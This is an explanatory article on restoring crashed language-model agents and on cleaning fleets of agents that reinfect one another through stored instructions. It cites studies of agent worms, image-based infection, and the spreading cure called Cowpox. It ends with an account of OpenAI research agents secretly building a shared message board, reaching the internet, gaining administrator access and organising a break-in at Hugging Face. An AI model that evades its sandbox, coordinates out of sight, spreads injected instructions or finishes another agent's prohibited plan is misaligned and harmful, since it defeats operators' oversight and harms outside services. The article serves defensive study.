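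Download records are also incomplete. Hugging Face's public pages show how many times a model was downloaded in the past month, but not who downloaded it. LAION now asks people for their affiliation before they can download the cleaned dataset. If LAION finds another fault, it could notify those people, but not anyone they had given a copy to.

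## Restoring a single agent from a checkpoint

An operator that holds every copy of an agent still doesn't control the banks, mailboxes and websites the agent has used. Suppose a user asks an agent to send $500 to a supplier named Bob. The agent creates a reference number and the bank transfers the money, but the agent crashes before saving any record of the payment. The software that runs the agent then restores the agent from its last checkpoint, a state saved just before the payment. The agent sees an unpaid bill and sends another $500 under a new reference number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

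The bank had a safeguard against duplicate payments. Payment services store reference numbers so that a program can safely repeat a request after losing its connection. If the number matches an earlier one, the service returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The restored agent used a new number, so the bank treated the request as a new payment.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *ACRFence* with a simulated bank and Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the language model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs in which they restored it, and in none of ten runs without a restoration. The comparison shows that the restoration caused the duplicate payments, but ten runs with one model are weak evidence of how often this would happen in other systems.

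Restoring an agent from a checkpoint does not undo changes it has made in outside systems. A bank, for example, keeps its own records, which restoring the agent does not alter. Computer scientists have worked on this kind of problem for half a century, mostly with programs that are more predictable than language models.

### The domino effect

In *System structure for software fault tolerance*, Randell (1975) looked for ways to recover from software design mistakes as well as broken hardware. In his scheme, a program saves its state, does a piece of work and tests the result. If the test fails, the program returns to the saved state and tries another method.

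Restoring a program from a checkpoint is harder when programs exchange messages. If one program returns to a state from before it sent a message, the recipient has acted on a message that the restored sender never sent. The recipient then has to roll back too, which may undo messages it sent to others. Randell called this chain of rollbacks the *domino effect*.

Suppose three agents work together: a buyer, a payments agent and a bookkeeper.

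| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | All three agents save checkpoints |
| 9:05 | The bookkeeper tells the payments agent how much money is left |
| 9:10 | The payments agent saves a checkpoint |
| 9:15 | The payments agent gives the buyer a spending limit |
| 9:20 | The buyer saves a checkpoint |
| 9:25 | The buyer reports an order to the bookkeeper |
| 9:30 | The bookkeeper saves a checkpoint |
| 9:35 | The buyer crashes |

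The buyer returns to 9:20, before it reported the order. The bookkeeper's 9:30 checkpoint includes that order, so the bookkeeper has to return to 9:00. That undoes the balance it sent at 9:05, which the payments agent's 9:10 checkpoint includes, so the payments agent returns to 9:00 as well. This in turn undoes the sending of the spending limit, which the buyer's 9:20 checkpoint includes, so the buyer also has to return to 9:00. Every agent had a checkpoint less than half an hour old, yet all three lose 35 minutes of work.

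### Consistent snapshots

The agents could have avoided this by coordinating their checkpoints. Randell proposed *conversations*, in which communicating programs arrange their saved states so that they can roll back together. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) described a way to record a consistent state of a whole system while it keeps running. They presented it as a tool for detecting conditions such as deadlock, in which every program is waiting for another, but the system can also be restored from the snapshot.

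A snapshot is consistent if every message it records as received is also recorded as sent. Any program can start a snapshot by saving its own state and sending a marker to every program it sends messages to. *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (Kshemkalyani and Singhal, 2008) describes how each program that receives its first marker saves its own state and sends out markers in turn, until every program has received a marker from each program that sends it messages and the snapshot is complete.

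Some messages will be in transit while the programs save. Each program therefore also saves the messages that arrive from another program after its own save and before that program's marker. Leue (2001) explains in *teleDistributed Systems* that the programs may save at different moments because these saved messages account for the difference.

The method assumes that messages from one program to another arrive in the order they were sent. If the buyer starts a snapshot at 9:20, its marker reaches the bookkeeper before the 9:25 report about the order, so the bookkeeper saves its state before it reads the report. After the crash, all three agents return to this snapshot and lose about 15 minutes instead of 35.

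Coordinated snapshots keep the agents consistent only with one another, because outside systems such as banks won't take part in them. If an agent sends a payment after the snapshot, restoring the agent doesn't reverse the payment.

### Sagas and compensating actions

The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* in 1987 to handle steps that nobody can erase. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If the task fails after step j, the system runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁. For example, a saga for a purchase might place an order, pay for it and book a delivery. If no delivery is available, the system requests a refund and then cancels the order.

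A compensating action rarely restores the starting state exactly. Bob may already have spent the $500, or may deduct a fee from the refund. The compensating action can also go wrong in the same way as the original action, since an agent that crashes while requesting a refund may request it twice.

Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Chang and Geng that applies sagas to groups of language model agents and has independent agents check the work. They point out that the system assumes every step has a compensating action and that it can reconstruct the earlier state. The first assumption fails if an agent emails confidential information to a stranger, because no later action can undo the disclosure.

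### Why a restored language model does something else

Much of this theory assumes that a program given the same inputs will do the same thing again. If the buyer were an ordinary program with a log of its inputs, it would restart from 9:20 and report the same order at 9:25. The bookkeeper could ignore the repeat and keep its state, so the rollback would not spread. But a language model agent might order something different, which would make the bookkeeper's record wrong.

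A model normally chooses each word with some randomness. Operators can turn this randomness down to zero, but Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in the chips can still change the text. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) add in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent may word a request differently after a restart, so a reference number calculated from the original request may not match.

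It is better for ordinary software to assign the number, tie it to the invoice and store it outside the agent's checkpoint. The second attempt to pay Bob's invoice then carries the same number, however the agent words the request. This wouldn't help if the restored agent bought from someone else, because the bank would correctly treat that as a different purchase.

Notes in long-term memory can also survive a restoration, as the purchasing assistants' notes did when the company restored only the old weights. Suppose the agent wrote, shortly before the crash, that Bob's receipts never arrive and it should pay without waiting for them. Checking the memory for damage won't expose this note, because it is exactly as the agent wrote it, and another agent can reinfect this one with it after the operator deletes it.

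Restoring an agent can also restore permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval, the agent uses it, and someone then restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before that use. The agent holds the approval again and has no record of having used it. Zheng and colleagues found that a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both of their attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

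These problems also occur outside experiments. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 popular tools for building or running agents, found reports of unwanted or repeated actions for all of them, and concluded that none guarantees that an action happens exactly once. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on other systems.

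In the code editor Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents, probably because they were editing the same project files. The rollback undid too much, whereas in the double-payment case it undid too little. The survey counted from one report for some tools to eight or more for others. The problem is therefore widespread, but these counts don't measure how often it occurs because popular tools attract more reports.

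Zheng and colleagues propose to record every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restoration, a second language model would compare each new request with this record. If the request repeated an earlier payment under a new number, the system would return the bank's earlier reply and send nothing. If the request differed in substance, such as in the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course. They haven't built this system, and the comparison will sometimes be difficult because, for example, a second monthly payment of $500 to Bob looks much like an accidental repeat of the first.

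### Five ways a correct restoration can fail

The most detailed measurements come from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*. In simplified form, they describe a restored system as

X = (S, R, W)

S is the part of the agent that the checkpoint covers, as it was when the checkpoint was saved. R is the rest of the agent, which may be newer than the checkpoint or may have restarted from scratch. W is the outside world as it is now. Each part may be intact, but the three may never have existed together before.

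Wu and colleagues ran 347 test tasks on each of five agent systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint, repeated the work that followed it, and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent needs | The agent remembers approving a settings file, but the file has reverted to an unapproved template | 67.2% |
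| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation records that the tests passed, but the code is from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
| The repeated work turns out differently | A new random selection of tests misses a defect that the original selection found | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of something it did outside | The agent creates a second access key, and the first stays active without anyone tracking it | 2.3% |

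The double payment is an example of the failure in the last row, which was rare mainly because few test tasks involved lasting effects on outside services. The 2.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent that pays bills all day. The high figures include any difference that could change the outcome of the task, and Wu and colleagues repeated the work three times to look for one. Two thirds of restorations therefore carried this kind of risk, but far fewer may have done harm.

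How a restore fails depends largely on what the system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's conversation and progress but not its files, and something necessary was missing in 90% of their runs. Hermes and Cline also save files, but they can restore the files and the conversation to different moments, and the restored parts didn't match in 70% of their runs.

E2B saves a complete virtual machine, including its memory and running programs, and had neither problem in any of its 347 runs. Repeated work still turned out differently in half of the runs, and the outside world had changed in 16%. A more complete checkpoint keeps the agent's own state consistent, but it can't make the agent repeat its choices or prevent changes in the outside world.

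The agent can't ensure that it pays a bill exactly once just by choosing when to save its progress. If it pays first and crashes before saving, it has no record of the payment and pays again. If it first saves that the bill is paid and crashes before paying, Bob never gets his money. Wu and colleagues built 96 small tasks involving payments, messages and changes to resources, and forced a crash between the two steps. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first. These figures don't measure how often crashes happen at that point, but they show that changing the order won't solve the problem. The agent has to check with the bank, or a record outside the checkpoint, to find out whether the payment went through.

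### Restoring the conversation and the files together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent can gain when its restored context and files do match. The system saves a checkpoint of both each time the language model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files together and adds the note to the context.

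One test asked an agent to repair an astronomy program and catalog image files, including six that were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the program but then ran the catalog tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there couldn't recreate them exactly. One that started over each time got the files back but lost its finished repairs, and it still hadn't met every requirement after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept the repairs, read its note about the setting and completed the task.

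Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4, then removed one part at a time.

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent carried on) | 62.2% |
| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Context with a note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files with a note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |

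Restoring the context without the files was worse than restoring nothing. The restored context had no record of the agent starting the work, but the results of its failed attempt were still in the folder. Restoring both without a note was also worse than restoring nothing, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

The note is useful here because the agent is trying to finish a task. If the operator is trying to remove a bad habit, a note written by the misbehaving agent could bring the habit back, so someone should read it before the restored agent does. An agent that crashes has no chance to write that it has already paid Bob.

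Zhuang and colleagues also tested AgentRewind on 50 runs in which an agent had failed repeatedly and given up. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% when the agent carried on from where it had stopped, but most of the runs still failed.

The gain also depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues assembled the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that are hard to reverse, which favors a system that can return to an earlier state. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. An automatic checker alerted the agents when their work was wrong, but agents in ordinary use often won't have one. The system also restores only files in the agent's working folder, so it can't undo emails or payments.

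### How often restoration would be enough

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to determine what could have prevented the failures. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake again. In the other four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared.

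The median run also went wrong early, after 18% of its length, and the failure became visible much later. A checkpoint from shortly before the visible failure would therefore usually include the mistake, so automatically restoring the latest one would often not help.

A language model made these judgments. No human checked how reliable they were, and nobody reran the tasks to confirm them. Almost none of the runs affected outside systems, so restoration may be able to save a smaller share of runs by agents that do. In an example Wang and colleagues give from another set of tests, an agent in a simulated company needed to ask a colleague a question. It renamed its own account to that colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

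There is hardly any evidence on how well recovery works for agents with long-term memory. Ding and colleagues collected 435 works on such agents and related subjects, published up to June 2026. They labeled 269 as covering memory retrieval and 27 as covering rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeds after memory has been corrupted, how much the agent loses, or how much time and computing recovery takes.

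The figure of 27 is an estimate. One coder labeled all the works and another independently labeled 236 of them. Of those 236, at least one coder marked 19 as covering rollback, but both marked only 11. The label also covers restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and, least often, undoing an outside effect such as a payment. A broader label, recoverability, applies to 112 works, but most of those are about removing data from a model's weights. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for research on rollback, so the shortage is probably real. They do mention two recent attempts to measure recovery, one of which times how long a group of agents takes to notice and correct faulty reasoning.

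### A procedure for the $500 payment

Suppose an agent saved a checkpoint at 10:00, paid Bob's invoice at 10:02 and crashed at 10:04. After it was restored from the checkpoint, it paid the invoice again at 10:06.

The operator should start keeping records before the agent handles any money. The most important is a log of outside actions, stored where restoring the agent can't erase it. Before each payment, ordinary software records the invoice, amount, recipient and reference number, then adds the bank's reply when it arrives. The operator also needs checkpoints that capture the conversation and the files at the same moment, and a record of when and why the agent wrote each note in its memory. All of these should use exact dates and version numbers, because expressions such as "now" and "current state" can change meaning when someone restores them later. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such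 expressions in their agents' records.

With this log, the software could have prevented the second payment. After the crash, it would have found an entry for Bob's invoice with no reply recorded, asked the bank whether that payment had gone through, and given the restored agent the answer. If the bank couldn't say, a person would have to decide before the agent paid anything.

If the software kept the log but did not check it, the operator may not discover the double payment until 11:00. The operator should first stop the agent and find out when the fault began. Here the 10:00 checkpoint is clean, so the operator can return to it and work through what has happened since.

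| Item | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Conversation and working files | Restores both to 10:00 |
| Payment at 10:02 | Leaves it, because Bob was owed the money |
| Payment at 10:06 | Compensates by requesting the $500 back, under one fixed reference number |
| Memory note about paying without waiting for receipts | Deletes it, with any summaries based on it |
| Memory note with another supplier's new address | Leaves it, after checking where it came from |
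| Manager's approval for the payment | Marks it as used |
| Account balance in the restored conversation | Replaces it with the current balance from the bank |

The operator then adds a line to the restored conversation stating that Bob's invoice is paid. If the agent's instructions or plan contributed to the fault, the operator corrects them, since the agent would otherwise follow them again. If the operator also goes back to older software, it has to check that this software can read the current data.

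Before reconnecting the agent to the real bank, the operator runs it from the restored state with a simulated bank and watches for another payment to Bob. The operator should repeat this many times, because the agent may act differently in each run. If the agent would still pay Bob in one run out of ten, the operator needs about 30 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

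## Cleaning a population of agents that reinfect one another

When agents exchange messages and files, a restored agent can pick up the same fault again from another agent. An operator can therefore repair thousands of agents correctly and find just as many faulty ones the next day. A simple model from epidemiology shows how fast the operator has to clean agents and when cleaning alone can't succeed.

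### How a stored instruction spreads

A behavior can spread between agents without changing any model's weights. An agent reads a message or a web page and writes part of it into its memory or settings files. Later, often at the start of the next session, the software that runs the agent puts the stored text back into the model's context, and the model acts on it. If the text includes an instruction to tell other agents, the agent passes it on, and the next agent may store it too. An agent is *infected* if it carries such an instruction and can pass it on.

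Images can spread in a similar way. Some agents keep an album of recent pictures and search it when they need one. An attacker can alter a picture so that agents tend to choose it, respond to it harmfully and send it to others.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe infection as a sequence in which untrusted text is stored, an agent later reads it, and the agent then takes a risky action. The stored text has no effect until an agent reads it, so they propose software that keeps untrusted text from returning to the context and limits what an agent may do after reading outside material. They found 31 places where such text could persist across three agent frameworks, and a cleanup that misses one of them may leave the agent infected.

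### How fast cleaning has to be

Suppose each infected agent infects β others per cycle when all the others are clean, and the operator cleans a share γ of the infected agents per cycle. If I of the N agents are infected, only a share 1 − I/N of contacts are with clean agents, so the number of infected agents changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

The first term counts new infections, and the second counts agents the operator has cleaned, which can be reinfected. A small infection grows if β is larger than γ. As it spreads, more contacts are with agents that are already infected, and growth stops when the infected share reaches 1 − γ/β. Cleaning agents one by one eliminates the infection only if γ exceeds β.

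In a fleet of 40,000 agents, if each infected agent has 5 contacts per cycle and each contact with a clean agent has an 8% chance of infecting it, then β = 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. If the operator cleans 5% of infected agents per cycle (γ = 0.05), infection settles at 1 − 0.05/0.4 = 87.5% of the fleet, or 35,000 agents. The operator then cleans 1,750 agents per cycle, and 1,750 clean agents become infected.

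At γ = 0.5 the outbreak dies out. The number of infected agents falls from 35,000 to about 4,000 in 10 cycles, but clearing the rest takes much longer because a small outbreak shrinks by only γ − β, or about 10%, per cycle. The expected number of infected agents drops below one after about 90 cycles.

The operator might instead clean every agent at once, miss one, and then return to γ = 0.05. The infection would return to half its old level, 17,500 agents, in about 30 cycles. Missing 35 agents, which is still a 99.9% success rate, shortens this to 20 cycles. If infection and cleaning happen at random, an infection left in a single missed agent has a γ/β chance, here one in eight, of dying out by itself. With ten missed agents, that chance is about one in a billion.

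The equation covers only infection from other agents. Suppose a contaminated shared folder also infects 1% of the clean agents per cycle. About 2,900 agents then stay infected even at γ = 0.5, and cleaning agents at any finite rate won't bring that number to zero until someone also cleans the folder.

### What immunity and fewer contacts change

Besides cleaning faster, an operator can make agents immune, for example with a warning or a software restriction, or reduce contact between them. The table shows the model's predictions for each response, starting from 35,000 infected agents.

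| Response | Infected agents in the long run | Cycles until fewer than one is left |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.05 | 35,000 | – |
| γ = 0.05, half as many contacts | 30,000 | – |
| γ = 0.05, a warning that prevents 9 in 10 infections | 0 | About 900 |
| γ = 0.05, cleaned agents stay immune | 0 | About 210 |
| γ = 0.05, no contact | 0 | About 210 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0 | About 90 |
| γ = 0.5, no contact | 0 | About 21 |

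If cleaning makes an agent permanently immune, even slow cleaning eventually ends the infection, because each agent needs cleaning at most once. But almost all of the 5,000 agents that were clean at the start still catch the infection before it dies out.

The operator can also immunize agents in advance. If a share v of the fleet is immune, the infection can't grow once β(1 − v) is below γ. An operator that cleans more slowly therefore needs to immunize more agents. At γ = 0.05, more than 87.5% of the fleet must be immune, compared with just over half at γ = 0.2.

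Halving contact lowers the long-run level of infection only from 35,000 to 30,000, but it slows the infection's return. After a cleanup that misses one agent, the infection takes about 69 cycles instead of 30 to reach half its long-run level. Cutting contact completely works much better, and combining it with fast cleaning works best, although the agents can't cooperate while contact is cut.

Immunity can also wear off. An agent may lose a warning when its operator restores an older configuration, or a protective note when its memory fills up. If immunity lasts 50 cycles on average and γ is 0.05, about 10,000 agents stay infected in the long run. That is far fewer than 35,000, but the operator has to keep cleaning indefinitely.

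### Agent Smith

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, applied a similar model to simulated agents that chatted about pictures. In each round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked the other about it. The second agent then saved the picture. If c is the share of agents carrying the harmful picture, the recursion from one round to the next is

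cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2

Here β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean partner, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. β is divided by 2 because only the questioner in each pair can infect its partner, so only half the agents can spread the picture in any round. The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ; otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If the picture infects every new partner, at least half the carriers must lose it in each round to contain it.

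Nobody cleaned these agents, and they recovered only when new pictures pushed the harmful one out of a full album. In tests with 256 agents whose albums held 10 pictures, 78% to 90% of the agents were behaving harmfully in round 16, depending on the picture. Agents with room for only two pictures lost the harmful one sooner, which slowed the infection but did not contain it. The share behaving harmfully was 44% to 56% in round 16 and still reached 90% by about round 24.

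The best-known result is a simulation of one million agents, almost all of which were behaving harmfully by about round 31. Gu and colleagues present this as infection from a single agent, but to save computation they started this run with the picture in 1,024 agents' albums. By their formula, starting with one agent would have added about 14 rounds if every exposure succeeded and no agent recovered. The difference is small because the time an outbreak needs grows only with the logarithm of the population.

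All the agents used small models from 2023 and had to chat with a partner every round, which made conditions ideal for an infection to spread. Plain-text instructions did not infect any of them. More recent agents can edit their own standing instructions, and plain text is now enough to infect them.

### What AgentWorm measured and what it assumed

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested text-based infection on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services. An infection counted as successful if the victim agent saved the instruction in its core settings file, carried out a test action after a restart and then passed the instruction on. The researchers tried five language models in an isolated network and used the results to project an outbreak.

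| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an infection attempt | 40% to 84% by model, 63% overall | Measured in 2,250 trials |
| Infections still present after five restarts | 90 of 90 | Measured |
| Population | 40,000 | Reported number of active OpenClaw instances |
| Contacts per agent per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Pattern of contact | Even mixing throughout the population | Assumed |
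| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5% or 50% | Assumed |
| Long-run infection | 95% to 97%, or 37% to 58% | Calculated |

The lower range in the last row is for 50% cleaning. Infection survives even when operators clean half the infected agents in every cycle because the measured success rates are much higher than the 8% in the worked example. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the model, operators would have to clean more than 67% of infected agents per cycle if every agent ran the most resistant model, and more than 81% if every agent ran the least resistant.

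These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. With one contact per cycle instead of five, 50% cleaning stops an outbreak at the average success rate. Converting per-cycle figures into continuous rates also changes the results. Zhang and colleagues do this and report a long-run infection rate of 37% for the most resistant model under 50% cleaning. Putting the per-cycle figures directly into the basic equation gives 75%.

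The measured rates may also be higher than they would be in ordinary use. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of eight conversational turns, and the first attempt alone succeeded 22% to 62% of the time. In real channels, other messages distract agents, and people might notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly for these reasons.

The tests of defenses are more useful to an operator than the projections. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped all the harmful test actions, but agents still passed on the instruction in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. An operator who checked only for harmful actions would think these agents were clean while they went on infecting others.

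Adding security rules to the agents' own instructions reduced the success rate of infection attempts from 65% to 37% at best. In the same model with 5% cleaning, that lowers long-run infection only from about 96% to 95%. A partial defense can protect many agents from a single attempt but barely reduce infection across the population when attempts keep coming.

The attack never succeeded when the agents' tools ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear when the session ends. The sandbox kept the instruction from reaching the real settings file. OpenClaw already offered this option, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had it switched on. A sandbox that discards every change also prevents some useful learning, because an agent can't make good updates to its own settings.

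### Cowpox, a cure that spreads

An operator may control only a few of the agents in a network. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those few could clean the rest by sending out a cure that spreads like the infection. The test used the same kind of picture-sharing agents as Agent Smith.

The process has four steps:

1. A defending agent talks to the others normally, and a language model checks its answers for harmful content.
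2. When the check finds something, the defender makes a cure. This is a harmless picture, adjusted so that the album search ranks it above the harmful one in the conversations where the harmful one would come up.
3. The defender replaces the harmful picture in its own album with the cure and passes the cure on in later chats.
4. An infected agent that receives the cure starts choosing it instead of the harmful picture, behaves normally and passes it on too.

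The harmful picture may still be in the album, but the agent no longer uses it. A clean agent is protected for as long as it keeps the cure.

The defender can make the cure from an ordinary picture it has seen before, or from the harmful picture itself to preserve any useful content. In a test on 200 pictures, agents' answers about cures made from the harmful pictures closely resembled their answers about the originals.

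The proof follows two shares of the population, r for infected agents and c for cured ones. In simplified form, they change at the rates

dr/dt = ½[βr(1 − r − c) − (ε − η)rc]

dc/dt = ½[εc(1 − c) − ηrc]

where β is the chance that an infected agent infects a clean partner, ε is the chance that a cured agent cures its partner, and η is the chance that an infected agent turns a cured partner back into an infected one. The cured share grows whenever ε(1 − c) is greater than ηr. Infected agents are all among the uncured, so r can't be larger than 1 − c. If ε is greater than η, the cured share therefore keeps growing until it reaches 100%. In other words, the cure wins if it converts infected agents faster than the infection converts cured ones.

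The proof of this conclusion assumes a large population that mixes at random and in which at least one agent already has the cure. It also assumes that agents have unlimited chat histories, never recover by themselves, and are equally easy to cure whether clean or infected. Real agents have limited memory, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a cured agent stays cured.

The experiments used 128 agents, each with a history of three exchanges. Without defenders, the share of agents behaving harmfully peaked at 99% or more in every test. When four of the agents, about 3%, were defenders, the share peaked at 55% to 78% and fell to between 0% and 3% by round 50.

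By round 32, 84% to 92% of agents had been infected at least once, so the cure came too late to protect most of them. With 16 defenders, infection peaked at only about 40%. Four defenders took longer to control outbreaks in larger populations of up to 512 agents, where each defender takes longer to meet the infection. In the basic model, the long-run infection level depends on rates and not on population size, so an operator who cleans a fixed share of infected agents doesn't face the same delay.

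On a single look, the defenders' check missed harmful content in 12.5% of test cases and raised false alarms in 2.8%. Missed cases did little damage because a defender usually saw the harmful picture again. Wu and colleagues expect few false alarms because there are few defenders, but each false alarm could release an unnecessary cure that spreads.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtained the cure and used it to make a stronger harmful picture. The new picture, released in round 65, caused a second, much smaller outbreak. They argue that defenders have an advantage because a cure only has to rank high in the album search, while a harmful picture must also produce harmful answers. That advantage doesn't stop agents from misbehaving while the defender prepares the next cure.

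Agents whose albums hold few pictures tend to drop the cure as well as the harmful picture, and can then catch the infection again. The cure can't restore information that agents lost during the outbreak. Agents may also keep talking about the same one or two cure pictures. Wu and colleagues tested all of this in only one simulated environment.

Cowpox has a further risk that these experiments don't measure. The cure spreads through the same weakness as the attack and reaches agents whose owners never agreed to receive it. If a cure were faulty, its maker couldn't recall it directly and might need to release another. Repairing the weakness would stop both the infection and the cure, so Cowpox makes most sense as an emergency measure for agents that nobody can update directly.

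### Warning agents about self-spreading ideas

An idea can also spread between agents through ordinary persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in a team of six coding agents and in long chains of agents that met in pairs. In the chains, the software wiped each agent's conversation between meetings, so an idea could continue down the chain only if the agent had written it into a file. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the claim that AI should dominate humans, and some included instructions to perform an action.

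Some models were much more susceptible than others. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action instructions even when the researchers put one in its standing instructions, and instead warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

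Where an agent stored the idea also affected how often it spread. Agents that had saved an action instruction in the file that the software loads at every start infected their next partner 55% of the time. Those that had saved it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because they failed to bring it up. If these rates held in a large network, an agent would need to meet about two others in the first case and six in the second to cause one new infection on average. An operator with limited time should therefore start by cleaning the files that load automatically.

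Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a short paragraph to the clean agents' instructions, warning them about ideas that promote their own spread. The warning made the agents almost totally immune, even to messages the researchers had developed specifically to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to rewrite its own instructions. Warned agents therefore reduce new infections and increase the rate of cleaning, which are the two terms of the epidemic equation.

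This result is much better than that of AgentWorm's best set of written rules. The two studies used different models and attacks, which may explain most of the gap. Some AgentWorm infections also arrived through add-on software that the agents installed, so the instruction could enter the settings file without passing through a conversation where a wary agent might reject it. Adding a warning takes little enough effort to try anywhere, but an operator should test it against every route by which its agents receive instructions.

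The ideas also changed as they spread. Some lost most of their original message after several meetings but kept infecting agents at the same rate. A message about AI rights, for example, became a general promise among agents to treat each other as real. An operator that searched memories for the original wording would miss these later versions and might conclude that the cleanup had worked.

Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an idea is widespread, the operator has to reset most of the infected agents at once or find a way to immunize them, because the remaining carriers will otherwise spread it again. They consider the present danger limited. The messages they tested failed to spread on a simulated social network until they combined one with conventional malicious software, and even then it spread only moderately. They also found attempted outbreaks on Moltbook, a real social network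 for AI agents, but none was very successful.

### Continuing another agent's unsafe work

Agents can also pick up harmful behavior from unfinished work that contains no instruction to spread. In the Tencent study *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that large failures may begin with one agent's rare mistake that others copy. In their epidemic model, agents can recover but gain no lasting immunity. An outbreak can grow if the average number of handoffs an infected agent makes before recovering, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the unsafe plan, exceeds one.

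To test recipients, the researchers built 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling medical information. A modified model with weakened safety training worked on each task up to the point of taking a prohibited action. A second model then received this history and the message "Continue". In separate runs, it received either a normal task or a direct request for the same prohibited action. The table gives the share of runs in which the second model took the prohibited action.

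| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe work to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A model that behaves well on normal tasks can still be likely to complete another agent's harmful plan. The two GLM models and DeepSeek were also considerably more dangerous when continuing such a plan than when asked directly, so a test using only direct requests would underestimate the problem.

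The pending action seems to matter most. When DeepSeek received only 25%, 50% or 75% of the earlier agent's output, it never took the prohibited action. GLM-5.3-flash did so in 6 of 60 such runs, and in all six the history still contained a complete tool call. An operator that hands over or restores an agent's work should therefore remove pending actions and check them again before they are carried out.

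These percentages are rough because they come from one run of each scenario. Zero harmful actions in 20 normal tasks is compatible with a true rate above 10%. A run without harm also doesn't show that the agent recovered, because DeepSeek often timed out or stopped without finishing. Most importantly, the experiment covered a single handoff of artificial work. It didn't measure whether the second agent would pass the plan to a third, and it showed no full outbreak.

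Wu and colleagues at Tencent propose training agents to reject and correct unsafe plans, isolating agents from one another, and quarantining those that misbehave. They didn't test how well these defenses work, but they examined how isolated agents are in practice. In one widely available setup for testing coding agents, two containers, the supposedly isolated environments in which the agents run, could exchange data over a default network. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the exchange.

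An operator trying to cut contact between agents first has to find the channels they use to communicate. Some of these may be outside its own systems, since OpenAI's agents communicated in 2026 through message boards that nobody had authorized.

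## The message boards of OpenAI's agents in 2026

OpenAI intended the agents that built these message boards to work alone. In spring 2026 it was training and testing new research models on large numbers of separate tasks. It gave each agent its own sandbox, often without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal store called Artifactory, and the agents discovered they could write to it as well as install software packages from it. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board in early July. Within three days they had a new one, which they used to organize a break-in at Hugging Face.

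### A board that began with a missing file

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it, and by the next day other agents were posting similar requests. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had given the agents a shared login to the store, so they didn't need to hack it.

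The agents soon exchanged information as well as requests on the board, and this information helped some of them reach the internet by 26 May. A month later, some agents had administrator access to the store.

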